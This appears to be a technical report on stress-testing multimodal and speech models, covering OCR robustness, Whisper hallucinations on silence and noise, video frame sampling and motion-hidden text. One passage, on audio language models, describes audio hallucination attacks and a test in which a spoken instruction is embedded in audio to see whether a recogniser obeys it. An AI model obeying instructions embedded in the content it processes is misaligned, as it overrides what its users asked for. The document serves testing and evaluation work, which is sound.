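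These drops seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' results, in which random strings harmed nearly every system less than any other alteration in English. A later version of DeepSeek-OCR misread only 3.8% of them. The newer model probably explains part of the difference, and the pages explain the rest. Lee and colleagues replaced about 4% of the words and left ordinary text around them, while Liang and colleagues left no ordinary text. Random capitals also make the task harder, since "s" and "S" differ mainly in size. A system's accuracy on a page of nonsense is therefore a poor estimate of how often it will misread one serial number on an otherwise ordinary screen.

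### Fonts, size and blur

Correctly spelled text can also be hard for models to read. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, each presented both as typed text and as a picture of that text. It scored answers, not transcriptions, so a model could misread a word and still get the question right. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 69.5% with typed questions to 57.8% with pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%.

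This gap varied with the appearance of the text. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking it was 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 points for 9-point text and 9.2 points for Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. In preliminary tests on two other models, standard fonts such as Arial and Times New Roman gave similar results, and accuracy improved as the letters grew to between 32 and 48 points. It then levelled off or dipped slightly at 64 points, where the text wrapped onto more lines.

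Liu and colleagues also tried running OCR first and giving the resulting text to the model. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 59.1% with typed questions and 52.3% with pictures. Accuracy rose from the picture score to 56.0% with text from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a specialised model, but fell to 33.2% with text from Tesseract. Tesseract had copied Lee and colleagues' misspelled English almost perfectly, but the formulas and code in these questions may explain its poor result. A program that copies prose faithfully may not be the best choice for a recorded lecture full of equations.

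In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) compared 18 distortions in a pilot with six models and 100 questions about images that contain text. They adjusted the distortions so that each changed the image by a similar amount on a standard measure of visual difference. On average, blur like that of textured glass removed 44.5% of the models' original accuracy, motion blur 29.2%, random noise 11.9% and lower contrast 4.4%. At these strengths, clips with added blur should expose many more errors than clips with lower contrast.

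For the full benchmark, Cheng and colleagues kept five distortions: glass blur, motion blur, a wavy deformation, artificial snow and a shift between the colour channels. They applied each at three strengths to 812 questions, mostly about existing images, and tested 18 systems. They chose the distortions partly for how well they separated the models, so the average drop doesn't estimate performance on everyday photographs.

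Models' ranking on clean images can reverse when the images are distorted. On charts, tables and geometry diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered 78.2% of the questions correctly with clean images and Gemini 3 Flash answered 71.5%. Under the worst distortion for each, Qwen kept 62.4% of its accuracy (about 49% correct) and Gemini kept 86.0% (about 62% correct). Distortion generally reduced accuracy more on these structured images than on documents and street signs. In the worst case, the 18 systems kept an average of 67.6% of their accuracy on structured images and 82.6% on the others.

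Cheng and colleagues tested combined distortions on one model, GPT-5.1, which answered 61.6% of the document and scene-text questions correctly with clean images. Coarse pixels and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, nearly twice the loss of about 6.6 points predicted by adding their separate effects, which is a good reason to test settings in pairs. Other combinations lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects. Coarse pixels and the wavy deformation together lowered it by only 1.9 points, but that is nine questions out of 482, so chance may have affected the comparison.

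Too much text in one image also makes it illegible, though the output may still be fluent. Liang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-OCR images of increasingly long stories. At 2,500 tokens, the Base setting copied the opening of a story about a phonograph almost perfectly. At 3,000 tokens, its output began with an invented sentence about the growth of the Internet. By 8,500 tokens, precision had fallen to zero in every setting except Small, which failed at 10,500. A tester who looks only for missing text would not notice the invented sentence.

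### Two texts in the same place

Reducing an image's resolution can reveal text that a model had missed, although it usually makes text harder to read. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) generated 300 images in which two phrases of equal length occupy the same space. One phrase is drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people each read a fifth of the images at two sizes, and six commercial models read all of them.

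The table shows how often the six models transcribed each phrase exactly. The ranges cover all the models and two prompts, one of which explained the two layers and how to separate them.

| Image size in pixels | Phrase | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | Outlined | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
| 512 × 512 | Shaded | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 64 × 64 | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 | Shaded | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

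At the larger size, people read both phrases in 96.0% of the images, while the models almost never read the shaded one. At the smaller size, the thin outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded phrase about as well as people did. So the models could recognise shaded letters, and the sharp outlines probably kept them from doing so at the larger size. İncidelen and colleagues didn't test the shaded phrase alone at the larger size, which would have confirmed this.

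Explaining the layers in the prompt mostly led to invented text. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then returned an average of 1.99 phrases per large image, but the second was usually unrelated to the shaded words. A tester who counted the phrases without checking them would have thought the prompt worked.

Watermarks and stamps can overlap other text in a similar way, although the study used only one artificial style. Running OCR on both the original frame and a reduced copy is a simple precaution. It is also risky to use the metamorphic relation that shrinking a frame can only remove text, because in these images a correct reading of the small version contains words that the models missed in the large one.

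### Text in video

These studies of spelling, legibility and layered text all used still images. They are directly relevant to a system that reads frames one at a time, but they don't test motion or text spread over several frames.

*MME-VideoOCR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a fixed benchmark of 2,000 questions about 1,464 videos, which come from existing datasets, online videos and AI-generated clips. Some questions need only one frame, such as those about the words on a particular sign. Others require the model to follow scrolling text, put together letters that appear out of order, or recognise a word from the path of a moving object.

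Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score of the 18 models, 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 46.0%. Those scores are out of date, but the kinds of failure are still useful for designing tests. The models did well when the relevant text appeared in one or a few frames. Most models scored below 60% on several tasks that required combining text across frames or understanding a whole video through its text. Shi and colleagues also found that the models often gave plausible wording instead of what was on screen, so the bias seen with still images also occurs in video.

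Higher resolution and better coverage of the video both improved the results, but a model with a limited number of tokens may have to choose between them. If token count is proportional to pixel count, doubling a frame's width and height quadruples the tokens it uses, so only a quarter as many frames fit. Fewer, sharper frames are better for small text that stays on screen, while more frames are better for large text that changes quickly, since words that appear only between sampled frames are lost at any resolution.

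A generated clip can separately test whether a system correctly combines text from different frames. Suppose a 40-character message scrolls at eight characters per second through a window that shows 12 characters at a time, so no single frame contains the whole message. If the system samples one frame per second, each frame shares four characters with the next, which is enough to join them. If it samples one frame every two seconds, the text moves 16 characters between samples, so four characters are missed each time and no reader could recover them reliably.

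The control is a clip that shows all 40 characters at once, in the same font and size. If a system transcribes the control correctly but garbles the scrolling version sampled at one frame per second, it probably has trouble joining the pieces, provided that each sampled frame is legible on its own. No four-character sequence should occur more than once in the message, because with an overlap of four characters, a message that contains "GATE" twice could be reconstructed in more than one way.

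## What do generated speech, noise and silence reveal about speech recognition?

Some OCR systems replace an unusual word on a sign with a more likely one. Speech recognisers can make similar errors, and the clearest test is a clip in which nobody speaks, because any word in the output is then an error. Word error rate can't measure this because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. Testers instead report the share of clips for which the recogniser outputs any text.

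### Silence, music and other sounds

Most of the published tests use Whisper, OpenAI's family of freely available speech recognisers. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested the large-v3 version on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of a quiet room, at six noise levels and seven durations. Large-v3 output words for 61.9% of these clips, 97.0% of 600 pieces of music and 89.9% of 1,168 recordings of other sounds without voices. The music may include some singing, so a few of the words output for music may be real.

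Large-v3 output at least a punctuation mark on every clip, so its error rate is 100% for all three sets if any output counts as an error. On 16 of the 42 room-tone clips, the output contained no words. A stray full stop would hardly mislead a reader, but it could matter to software that treats any non-empty transcript as speech. Turbo, a smaller and more recent version of Whisper, output words on 59.5% of the room-tone clips, one clip fewer than large-v3. With so few clips, each one changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points.

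Other published hallucination rates for large-v3 vary widely and are hard to interpret without knowing the recordings, settings and counting rule used. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output as a hallucination and reported a rate of 99.97% on 8,732 recordings of city noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) used the same recordings but counted only output that passed Whisper's built-in filter for non-speech, and reported 76.08%. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found letters or numbers in the output for 40.3% of 301,317 files.

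How often the problem appears can depend heavily on the choice of recordings. Zolkepli searched several public collections for clips where large-v3 repeated itself or output words although a speech detector found no speech. This happened on 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with a lot of background noise. It happened on 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but keeps only the stretches with speech.

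### Where the words come from

Whisper's encoder processes the sound, and its decoder generates the transcript one token at a time from the encoder's output and the text so far. According to Zolkepli, the decoder works like a language model, so when the sound provides little evidence, its tendency to produce fluent text dominates and it outputs a sentence instead of stopping.

The invented words fit this explanation. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of the hallucinations that Barański and colleagues collected, and some others were subtitle credits. They attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. The same recording often produced different text when they cut it to another length, so the sound itself doesn't determine the phrase.

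Wang and colleagues tested the decoder's role directly by switching off 3 of its 20 attention heads, the parts that select which information to use at each step. The hallucination rate fell from 99.97% to 24.10%, but the word error rate on clear English speech rose from 2.12% to 3.57%. Conformer-CTC, a recogniser without this kind of text-generating decoder, had a hallucination rate of 13.52%.

The encoder also affects whether Whisper hallucinates. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the encoder's activations can be used to predict which non-speech clips will lead to hallucinations. Altering those activations reduced large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33%. The encoder may therefore pass on something that resembles speech, which the decoder then turns into a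 sentence.

Aparin and colleagues also explain why Whisper's own filter misses many of these errors. The filter discards a segment only if the model gives a high probability that there is no speech and has low average confidence in the words it generated, so it keeps invented sentences that have high confidence.

### Why a silence test is not enough

A program that always returns an empty transcript would get a perfect score on silence. Wang and colleagues accidentally produced a similar model when they retrained Whisper's whole decoder on noise labelled with empty transcripts. Its hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but its word error rate on speech rose to 100%.

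Zolkepli therefore added tests in which silence is the wrong answer. One uses 1,440 clips of a sound or word repeated a known number of times. The score is

repeat ratio = repeats in the transcript / repeats in the audio

If a voice says "no" five times and the transcript contains it ten times, the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means the recogniser left out some of the repeats. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 1.00 for large-v3, so at least 95% of its transcripts had no extra repeats. It was 18.3 for turbo, and 55.0 and 73.3 for two versions that the company Mesolitica retrained for Malay. One of these, Malaysian-turbo-v3, also deleted the speech in 58.0% of the clips. Those deletions would have passed a test that counted only extra repeats.

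Another test uses phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". A recogniser should still transcribe these phrases when someone says them. Zolkepli collected 40,891 of them from public lists, discarded the many that appeared only once, and generated speech from most of the rest. The test set has 6,267 clips in 83 languages. The table compares three versions of Whisper with a hypothetical program that outputs nothing.

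| Measure | Large-v3 | Turbo | Malaysian-turbo-v3 | Program that outputs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words on room tone | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Words on music | 97.0% | 96.7% | 31.0% | 0% |
| Words on other sounds | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 68.0% | 41.1% | 0% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.6% | 100% |

The comparison of spoken phrases favours large-v3 somewhat, because Zolkepli had used that version to decide which synthetic clips were clear enough to keep.

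Zolkepli concludes that recognisers face a trade-off between missing phrases and hallucinating, based on a correlation of 0.63 between hallucination and phrase recovery across five models. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about a quarter of the time. The other Malay version is also a counterexample, since it recovered only 31.3% of the phrases and still output words on 76.0% of the non-speech sounds.

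### Sounds before, after and over speech

Real recordings usually mix speech with other sounds. Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds lasting 1, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. They made 416,000 files by putting the sounds before the speech, after it or on both sides, with and without noise over the speech. Because Whisper had transcribed the originals correctly, any error came from the added sound.

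The table shows the share of files with a detected hallucination.

| Length of added sound | No noise over the speech | Noise over the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% | 46.1% |

Duration mattered far more than overlap. The speech lasted about 10 seconds on average, and Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, so the longer additions often pushed a file into a second segment. Barański and colleagues think this is one reason for the increase. A tester could check this with pairs of 29- and 31-second clips. They also report that the position of the sound mattered, but their results combine the positions, so the size of that effect is unclear.

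Silence caused nearly as many hallucinations as sound. The rate was 17.1% in 960 files with silence in place of the added sounds, compared with 21.1% for the sounds. Silence mostly produced stock phrases, while the sounds mostly produced loops, in which the transcript repeats the same words. The detector could flag only loops and phrases on a list, so it would have missed a newly invented sentence.

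### Speech in noise

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on real speech with added noise, echo, inserted silence and missing stretches. At an SNR of 0 dB, the word error rate rose from 7.8% to 12.1% for large-v3 and from 4.7% to 7.4% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a newer recogniser built on a language model. Both rates rose by a little over half, so Qwen3-ASR's lead in noise reflects its lower error rate before noise was added. Strong echo raised the rates only to 8.4% and 5.0%.

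These averages hide large differences between speakers. On another dataset, noise at 10 dB raised Qwen3-ASR's word error rate from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but lowered it from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones. Inserting silence three-quarters as long as the recording raised large-v3's rate from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England but lowered it from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents. A tester who used only one synthetic voice could reach the wrong conclusion about the effect of silence.

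A few clips can also sharply raise the average error rate. In Zolkepli's test of 1,200 noisy clips, Malaysian-turbo-v3 had a word error rate of 58.7%. Without the roughly 1% of clips in which the transcript repeated the same text in a loop, the rate was 25.6%. Reporting both figures shows whether a system misrecognises many words or occasionally repeats itself.

### Altering recordings and generating new speech

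Automated tests used altered speech well before these studies. *DeepCruiser* (2018) changes the volume, pitch and speed of recordings, filters out high or low frequencies, and adds white noise. In *SR-MT*, a metamorphic test, products from iFLYTEK, Baidu and Google failed to recognise an average of 13.5% of words at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB.

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *ASRTest*, added a way to choose which altered clips to test. Their tool has three families of transformations that imitate practical conditions, and the oracle is a metamorphic relation between the original and altered speech. To guide the search, it uses Gini impurity, whose usual formula is

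G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the probability that a model gives to option i. If the model gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.9 and "fifty" 0.1, G is 0.18. If it gives each 0.5, G is 0.5. The search favours clips with a high G, where the model is least certain.

Ji and colleagues tested four recognisers on four datasets, and retraining them on the generated clips improved recognition by 19.1% on average. However, a search for uncertainty may miss the invented sentences that pass Whisper's filter, because the model often generates them with high confidence.

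Generating speech from scratch allows the tester to vary the pronunciation itself. CrossASR looks for sentences that cause errors, whereas GATAS, a tool that Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) describe in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, keeps the sentence and changes how a synthetic voice says it. A TTS program represents each phoneme, or unit of sound, as a list of numbers h. GATAS mixes it with random numbers z:

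h′ = (1 − κ) h + κ z

Each phoneme has its own setting κ, which ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (fully random). An evolutionary search looks for values that change the important words in the transcript while keeping the sound close to the original. The search succeeded on 98% of sentences with Whisper. Listeners rated the altered speech 4.81 for technical quality and 3.86 for semantic quality, compared with 4.92 and 4.01 for the originals.

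Methods that altered the waveform directly succeeded about as often, but some made the speech nearly unintelligible. The ratings suggest that GATAS mostly avoids this. However, changing one phoneme could make the voice say "night" instead of "light", and then "night" would be the correct transcript. An average rating can't rule this out for a particular clip, so a person has to check each failure.

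### Newer recognisers and audio language models

Some newer systems are much less prone to looping than Whisper. Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of the audio in about 26,000 recordings and counted the extra words in the transcripts.

| Recogniser | Extra words | Share from loops |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech, 2B and 8B | 7,689 and 10,187 | 49% to 57% |
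| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1,353 | 3% |

Ginjala and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-ASR added 38 times fewer words than Whisper small, but the difference from Whisper large-v3 is a factor of about eight. They suggest that loops become more common when a recogniser compresses the audio heavily before passing it to the language model, as Granite-Speech does. The results fit this explanation, but the recognisers also differ in training data and language models, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of compression.

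*NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports hallucination rates between 0.007% and 1.8% for Qwen3-ASR and four other recent models, on benchmarks that include dialects and song lyrics. These rates cannot be compared with Whisper's 61.9% on room tone, because the benchmarks test speech and singing, not silence.

Recognisers built on language models also fail in ways specific to them. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists translating speech instead of transcribing it, carrying out spoken instructions, repeating text and deleting large parts of it. To check whether a recogniser carries out spoken instructions, a tester can have a synthetic voice say "translate the next sentence into French" and then continue in English. The correct transcript includes the instruction and leaves the next sentence in English.

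Audio language models, which answer questions about sound, can invent speech too. In examples from *HalluAudio* (2026), several models produced fluent transcripts of a clip without intelligible speech, although others declined to answer. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to mislead models both with questions about absent sounds and with synthetic speech describing events that never happened. They succeeded in 79.65% of attempts on Gemini 3 Pro, since replaced by newer models, and 95.35% on Audio Flamingo 3. The rates are high partly because the attacks were designed to mislead.

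Adding a silent audio track can change a model's answer to a question unrelated to sound. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave audio language models written reasoning problems together with irrelevant audio. Silence made the answers as unstable as synthetic noise did, and longer audio did more harm. A tester who uses silence as a control should therefore also try the question with no audio track.

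### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to put a speech detector, also called a voice-activity detector, in front of the recogniser. On a new set of speech files with added sounds, Barański and colleagues measured a word error rate of 104.8% for Whisper alone. Adding the Silero detector reduced it to 8.0%, while adding WebRTC reduced it only to 68.3%.

A phrase filter instead removes loops and commonly invented phrases from the finished transcript. It reduced the word error rate to 17.1%, or to 6.5% when combined with Silero. Barański and colleagues report no remaining hallucinations with the filter, but this was guaranteed because their detector looked for the same loops and phrases the filter had removed.

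A phrase filter can't safely remove words that people often say. Barański and colleagues left "thank you" and "so" off their list for this reason, although "thank you" made up about a quarter of the hallucinations. In Wang and colleagues' test on city noise, Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the recordings as "so". A filter using a list that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built from a smaller dataset lowered the hallucination rate on those recordings only slightly, from 76.08% to 75.41%.

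Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also tried editing the decoder's activations while it runs. They compared non-speech clips that led to invented text with clips that didn't, and found a few directions B in which the activations differed most. They then removed that part of each activation h:

h′ = h − α (h Bᵀ) B

where α sets the strength. The selective version makes this change only when Whisper's estimated probability of no speech is above a low threshold. The table gives their results for large-v3, including WhisperX, which combines Whisper with a voice-activity detector.

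| Method | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate, clear speech | Speech clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Stricter built-in filter | 46.0% | 4.15% | 0.08% |
| WhisperX | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Selective editing | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Editing every clip | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

WhisperX looks like the best choice here unless running a separate detector is impractical. But detectors recognise clear audiobook speech more easily than quiet speech, and in the earlier tests on whispering, using Silero made Whisper's transcripts much worse.

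Wang and colleagues changed the recogniser itself by retraining only the three attention heads they had identified, on noise paired with empty transcripts. The hallucination rate on city noise fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, and the word error rate on English speech rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. They didn't test other languages, where Zolkepli's results suggest that the error rate could rise more.

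Zolkepli retrained large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. All the training sets included non-speech audio and some ordinary speech. The table shows the configuration Zolkepli considers best.

| Measure | Original | Retrained without the phrases | Retrained with the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on real clips without speech | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
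| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

The original's 99.9% is high partly because many of the clips came from a search for large-v3's failures. With the phrases, the retrained model output words on only one of the 42 room-tone clips.

Adding the phrases reduced hallucinations on real clips in 31 of the 33 configurations, but this configuration was one of the two exceptions. Its advantage is that it became quieter than the original and could still transcribe the phrases. Adding them also lowered the share of training clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%, so it is unclear whether those particular phrases were necessary. Another run with the same number of ordinary spoken phrases would help settle this.

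## What do changes in frame timing and file structure reveal?

A system that samples one frame per second from a 30-frame-per-second video ignores almost 97% of the frames, so whether it catches a brief event depends partly on luck. Suppose it takes one frame every s seconds, and a sign appears at a random moment and stays for d seconds. The wait from the sign's appearance to the next sampled frame is equally likely to be anything from 0 to s. The system samples the sign if that wait is shorter than d, so

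P(sampled) = min(1, d / s)

At one frame per second, text visible for half a second has a 50% chance of appearing in a sampled frame, and a sign visible for two seconds will always appear. In NVIDIA's example of 8 frames per 30-second chunk, the frames are 3.75 seconds apart, so the two-second sign has only a 53% chance.

The randomness here comes from when the sign appears. If a sampler takes frames at exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, it misses text shown from 3.2 to 3.7 seconds on every run and catches text shown from 2.8 to 3.3 seconds on every run. Running one clip a hundred times therefore can't reveal the 50% chance of catching the sign, so the tester has to vary the starting time. A sign that flashes on for half a second and off for half a second can also mislead the tester, because it will be on in every sampled frame or in none of them.

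### Finding the sampling interval

A sweep of durations can reveal the interval. Suppose a tester makes 100 clips for each duration, with random starting times and a different number on each sign, and gets these results:

| Sign visible for | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 23 |
| 0.5 seconds | 45 |
| 0.75 seconds | 68 |
| 1 second | 90 |
| 2 seconds | 90 |

The score rises in a straight line and levels off at one second, which suggests that the system samples one frame per second. It levels off at 90 because the system misreads some signs that it does sample. If r is the chance of reading a sampled sign correctly, then

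P(correct) = r × min(1, d / s)

and here r is 0.9.

Varying the starting time in small steps is more precise. The tester flashes a number for a tenth of a second, starting a tenth of a second later in each clip. If the system reports only the numbers that start at 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 seconds, the interval between sampled frames is one second. The steps should be no longer than the flash, or a sampled frame could fall at a time when no clip shows a number.

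One clip can replace most of this sweep if every frame shows a different code and the tester asks for all the codes. Random codes are better than frame numbers because a model that has read 0, 30 and 60 may guess 90 without seeing it. The tester should repeat the measurement with longer clips. If the interval between sampled frames grows with clip length, the system takes a fixed number of frames per clip instead of a fixed number per second.

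### How current services sample video

Google's documentation page *Video understanding* says that Gemini models sample video at one frame per second by default, and warns that this may miss details in videos with rapid motion. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* gives a default of two frames per second for its Qwen models, adjustable from 0.1 to 10. If a video would yield more than the maximum number of frames, the service spaces the frames evenly over the whole video. AWS's *Multimodal understanding* says that Amazon Nova 2 Lite samples one frame per second for videos of up to 16 minutes, and 960 frames in total for longer ones.

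The formula turns these rules into the chance of sampling half-second text:

| Service | One-minute video | One-hour video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default mode | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen, with a maximum of 2,000 frames | 100% | 28% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 50% | 13% |

The 2,000-frame maximum comes from Alibaba Cloud's sample code for estimating costs, and the actual maximum depends on the model. The Amazon figure for an hour is also uncertain. The page that gives the 960-frame limit also has a table that lists 1,200 frames for a 20-minute video, or one per second. If the table is right, the chance for longer videos may stay at 50%. A sweep on a 20-minute clip would show which is correct, since the interval between frames would be 1.25 seconds under the 960-frame limit and one second under the table.

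Sometimes the program that calls the model chooses which video frames to send. The example program in OpenAI's *Processing and narrating a video with GPT-4.1-mini's visual capabilities* extracts the frames and sends a selection of them as images. A timing test of a product built this way mainly tests the code that picks the frames.

Gemini needs two frames per second to catch every sign that appears for half a second, which doubles the image tokens from 66 to 132 per second at low resolution. Google's newer agentic mode avoids sampling the whole video so densely. Doshi and Lučić (2026) write in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* that the model can search a video and look again at chosen moments at a higher frame rate. They say that one frame per second easily misses split-second changes.

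The simple formula doesn't apply here because the choice of frames depends on the question, as with *SleuthVLM*. If a sign appears only between the first few frames sampled, nothing prompts the model to examine that part of the video more closely. A tester can ask both "What numbers appear in this video?" and "What number appears about three seconds in?" If only the second question gets the right answer, the system can read the sign but didn't find it without being given the approximate time.

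### Missed or misread?

When an answer leaves out the gate number, the system may never have sampled a frame showing the sign, or it may have sampled one and failed to read the sign. In a pipeline, the tester can check the saved frames, but with a commercial model the tester has to infer the cause from the pattern of errors.

An altered number is the easiest error to diagnose, because a system that answers "GATE 74" instead of "GATE 14" almost certainly received a frame with the sign in it. If the number is missing, showing the sign for longer reveals whether timing was the problem. If the system still fails, sending one frame as a still image helps show whether the model can read the lettering at all.

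The system may also sample the sign but represent it less clearly if it appears in only one of two frames that are processed together. Alibaba Cloud's sample code counts tokens for pairs of frames, and *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes how one earlier Qwen model processes small patches that span two frames. When the sign appears in only one frame of a pair, its letters share tokens with a blank background. The tester can check for this effect by comparing signs that last for one sampled frame with signs that last for two.

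Resizing can cause misreadings too. AWS resizes every video to 672 × 672 pixels, whatever its original shape. The letters in the 1280 × 720 gate clip would keep 93% of their height but only 53% of their width, so a test on the original frame would overestimate how legible they are to the model.

### Words that only motion reveals

In the tests described so far, a single well-chosen frame contains the answer. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpookyBench, a fixed benchmark of 451 videos in which no single frame does. Each video looks like black-and-white static when paused, but a word, an object or a moving scene becomes visible when it plays.

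To hide a word, the generator draws it as a mask and creates two random noise patterns. At time t, the brightness of a pixel at position (x, y) is

N₁(x, y + vt) inside the letters, and N₂(x, y − vt) outside them

where v is the speed, and noise that leaves one edge of the picture returns at the opposite edge. The letters and the background therefore move in opposite directions. People group the dots that move together and see the word.

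Six people identified 98.0% of the content on average, while all 29 model versions, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0%. Some of the Qwen models answered "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained, so a tester who read only one such answer might have thought the model had misread that particular video.

People need many frames per second to do this. In a separate test, three people watched 120 of the videos at reduced frame rates:

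| Frames per second | Words identified | Objects identified | All content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 35.8% | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| 30 | 95.8% | 97.5% | 95.6% |

A person who received only one frame per second, as Gemini does by default, would also score zero. Upadhyay and colleagues addressed this by testing four models, GPT-4o and three versions of Qwen, at the same five frame rates. All four scored 0% at every rate, so slow sampling alone probably doesn't explain their failure. Gemini wasn't among the four, so its zero could still be due to sampling. A repeat of the test would need to raise the model's sampling rate as well as the frame rate of the file.

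Two models trained on 400 of the videos still scored 0% on the rest. But 400 videos is a small training set, so this is weak evidence that the models' design makes the task impossible for them.

In another experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues used optical flow, a standard method that estimates how each part of the picture moves, to find the edges between the moving regions, and drew these edges onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose to 59.1% overall and 83.3% on objects, but only to 3.5% on moving scenes. The information was in the frames, and GPT-4o could often use it once ordinary software had turned the motion into visible outlines.

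Upadhyay and colleagues still report 0% in the version of their paper for CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the zeros don't show how the best current systems would do. A model that can run code might compute the optical flow itself.

### Is this a useful ability to test?

SpookyBench tests whether models can read words hidden in static, which video services rarely have to do. Upadhyay and colleagues compare its clips to fireflies' flashes and Morse code, but a flashing light is visible in individual frames, so a model could follow Morse code and still fail SpookyBench. A low score would be a poor reason to reject a product that summarises lectures.

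The benchmark is more useful as a warning that a model may be weak at detecting motion generally, and some evidence of this comes from less artificial material. *The Escalator Problem* (2025) describes models that were shown two neighbouring escalators and either got the directions wrong or reported no movement. In *Stress Tests REVEAL*, researchers trained simple classifiers to recover the camera's movement (zooming in, zooming out, panning left or panning right) from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The classifier that used the vision encoder's output was right 39.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. More complex classifiers might have recovered more.

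An encoder's training may matter as well as its design. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared how four video encoders respond to noise that stays the same from frame to frame and noise that changes. Only V-JEPA 2.1, which was trained to predict missing parts of videos, responded appreciably differently to the two. The difference was still small, at 0.014 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and it doesn't show that the encoder could read a hidden word.

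Some apparent failures to detect motion are really sampling failures. If an escalator moves three-quarters of a step between sampled frames, the frames look the same as if it had moved a quarter of a step backwards. If it moves exactly one step, it seems to stand still. For a repeating pattern with spacing p and speed v, the frames reveal the direction only if

v × s < p / 2

A tester can generate a video of moving stripes 40 pixels apart and sample it once per second. If the stripes move at 10 pixels per second, the sampled frames show the direction clearly. At 30 pixels per second, the stripes seem to move 10 pixels the other way between frames, so a model that reports this wrong direction has interpreted its frames correctly. Slow stripes are therefore a fairer test of motion perception than fast ones, which test the sampler. Unlike SpookyBench's videos, stripes resemble things a camera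 might film.

### How a small file becomes a large one

A file can also cause trouble regardless of what its pictures show. Video compression stores occasional complete pictures, called key frames, and describes most other frames by how they differ from their neighbours. A grey background that doesn't change takes up almost no space. But to analyse a frame, the software has to rebuild every pixel. At three bytes per pixel, one for each colour, a frame of the gate clip needs

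1280 × 720 × 3 = 2,764,800 bytes

or about 2.8 MB. All 360 frames need about 1 GB, although the compressed file would probably be smaller than 1 MB. If a system keeps every decoded frame in memory, a limit on file size offers little protection.

Sampling during decoding saves a lot of memory. A system that keeps one frame per second and discards the rest needs about 33 MB for the same 12 frames. Sampling saves less time, because the decoder usually has to rebuild the discarded frames to reach the ones it needs.

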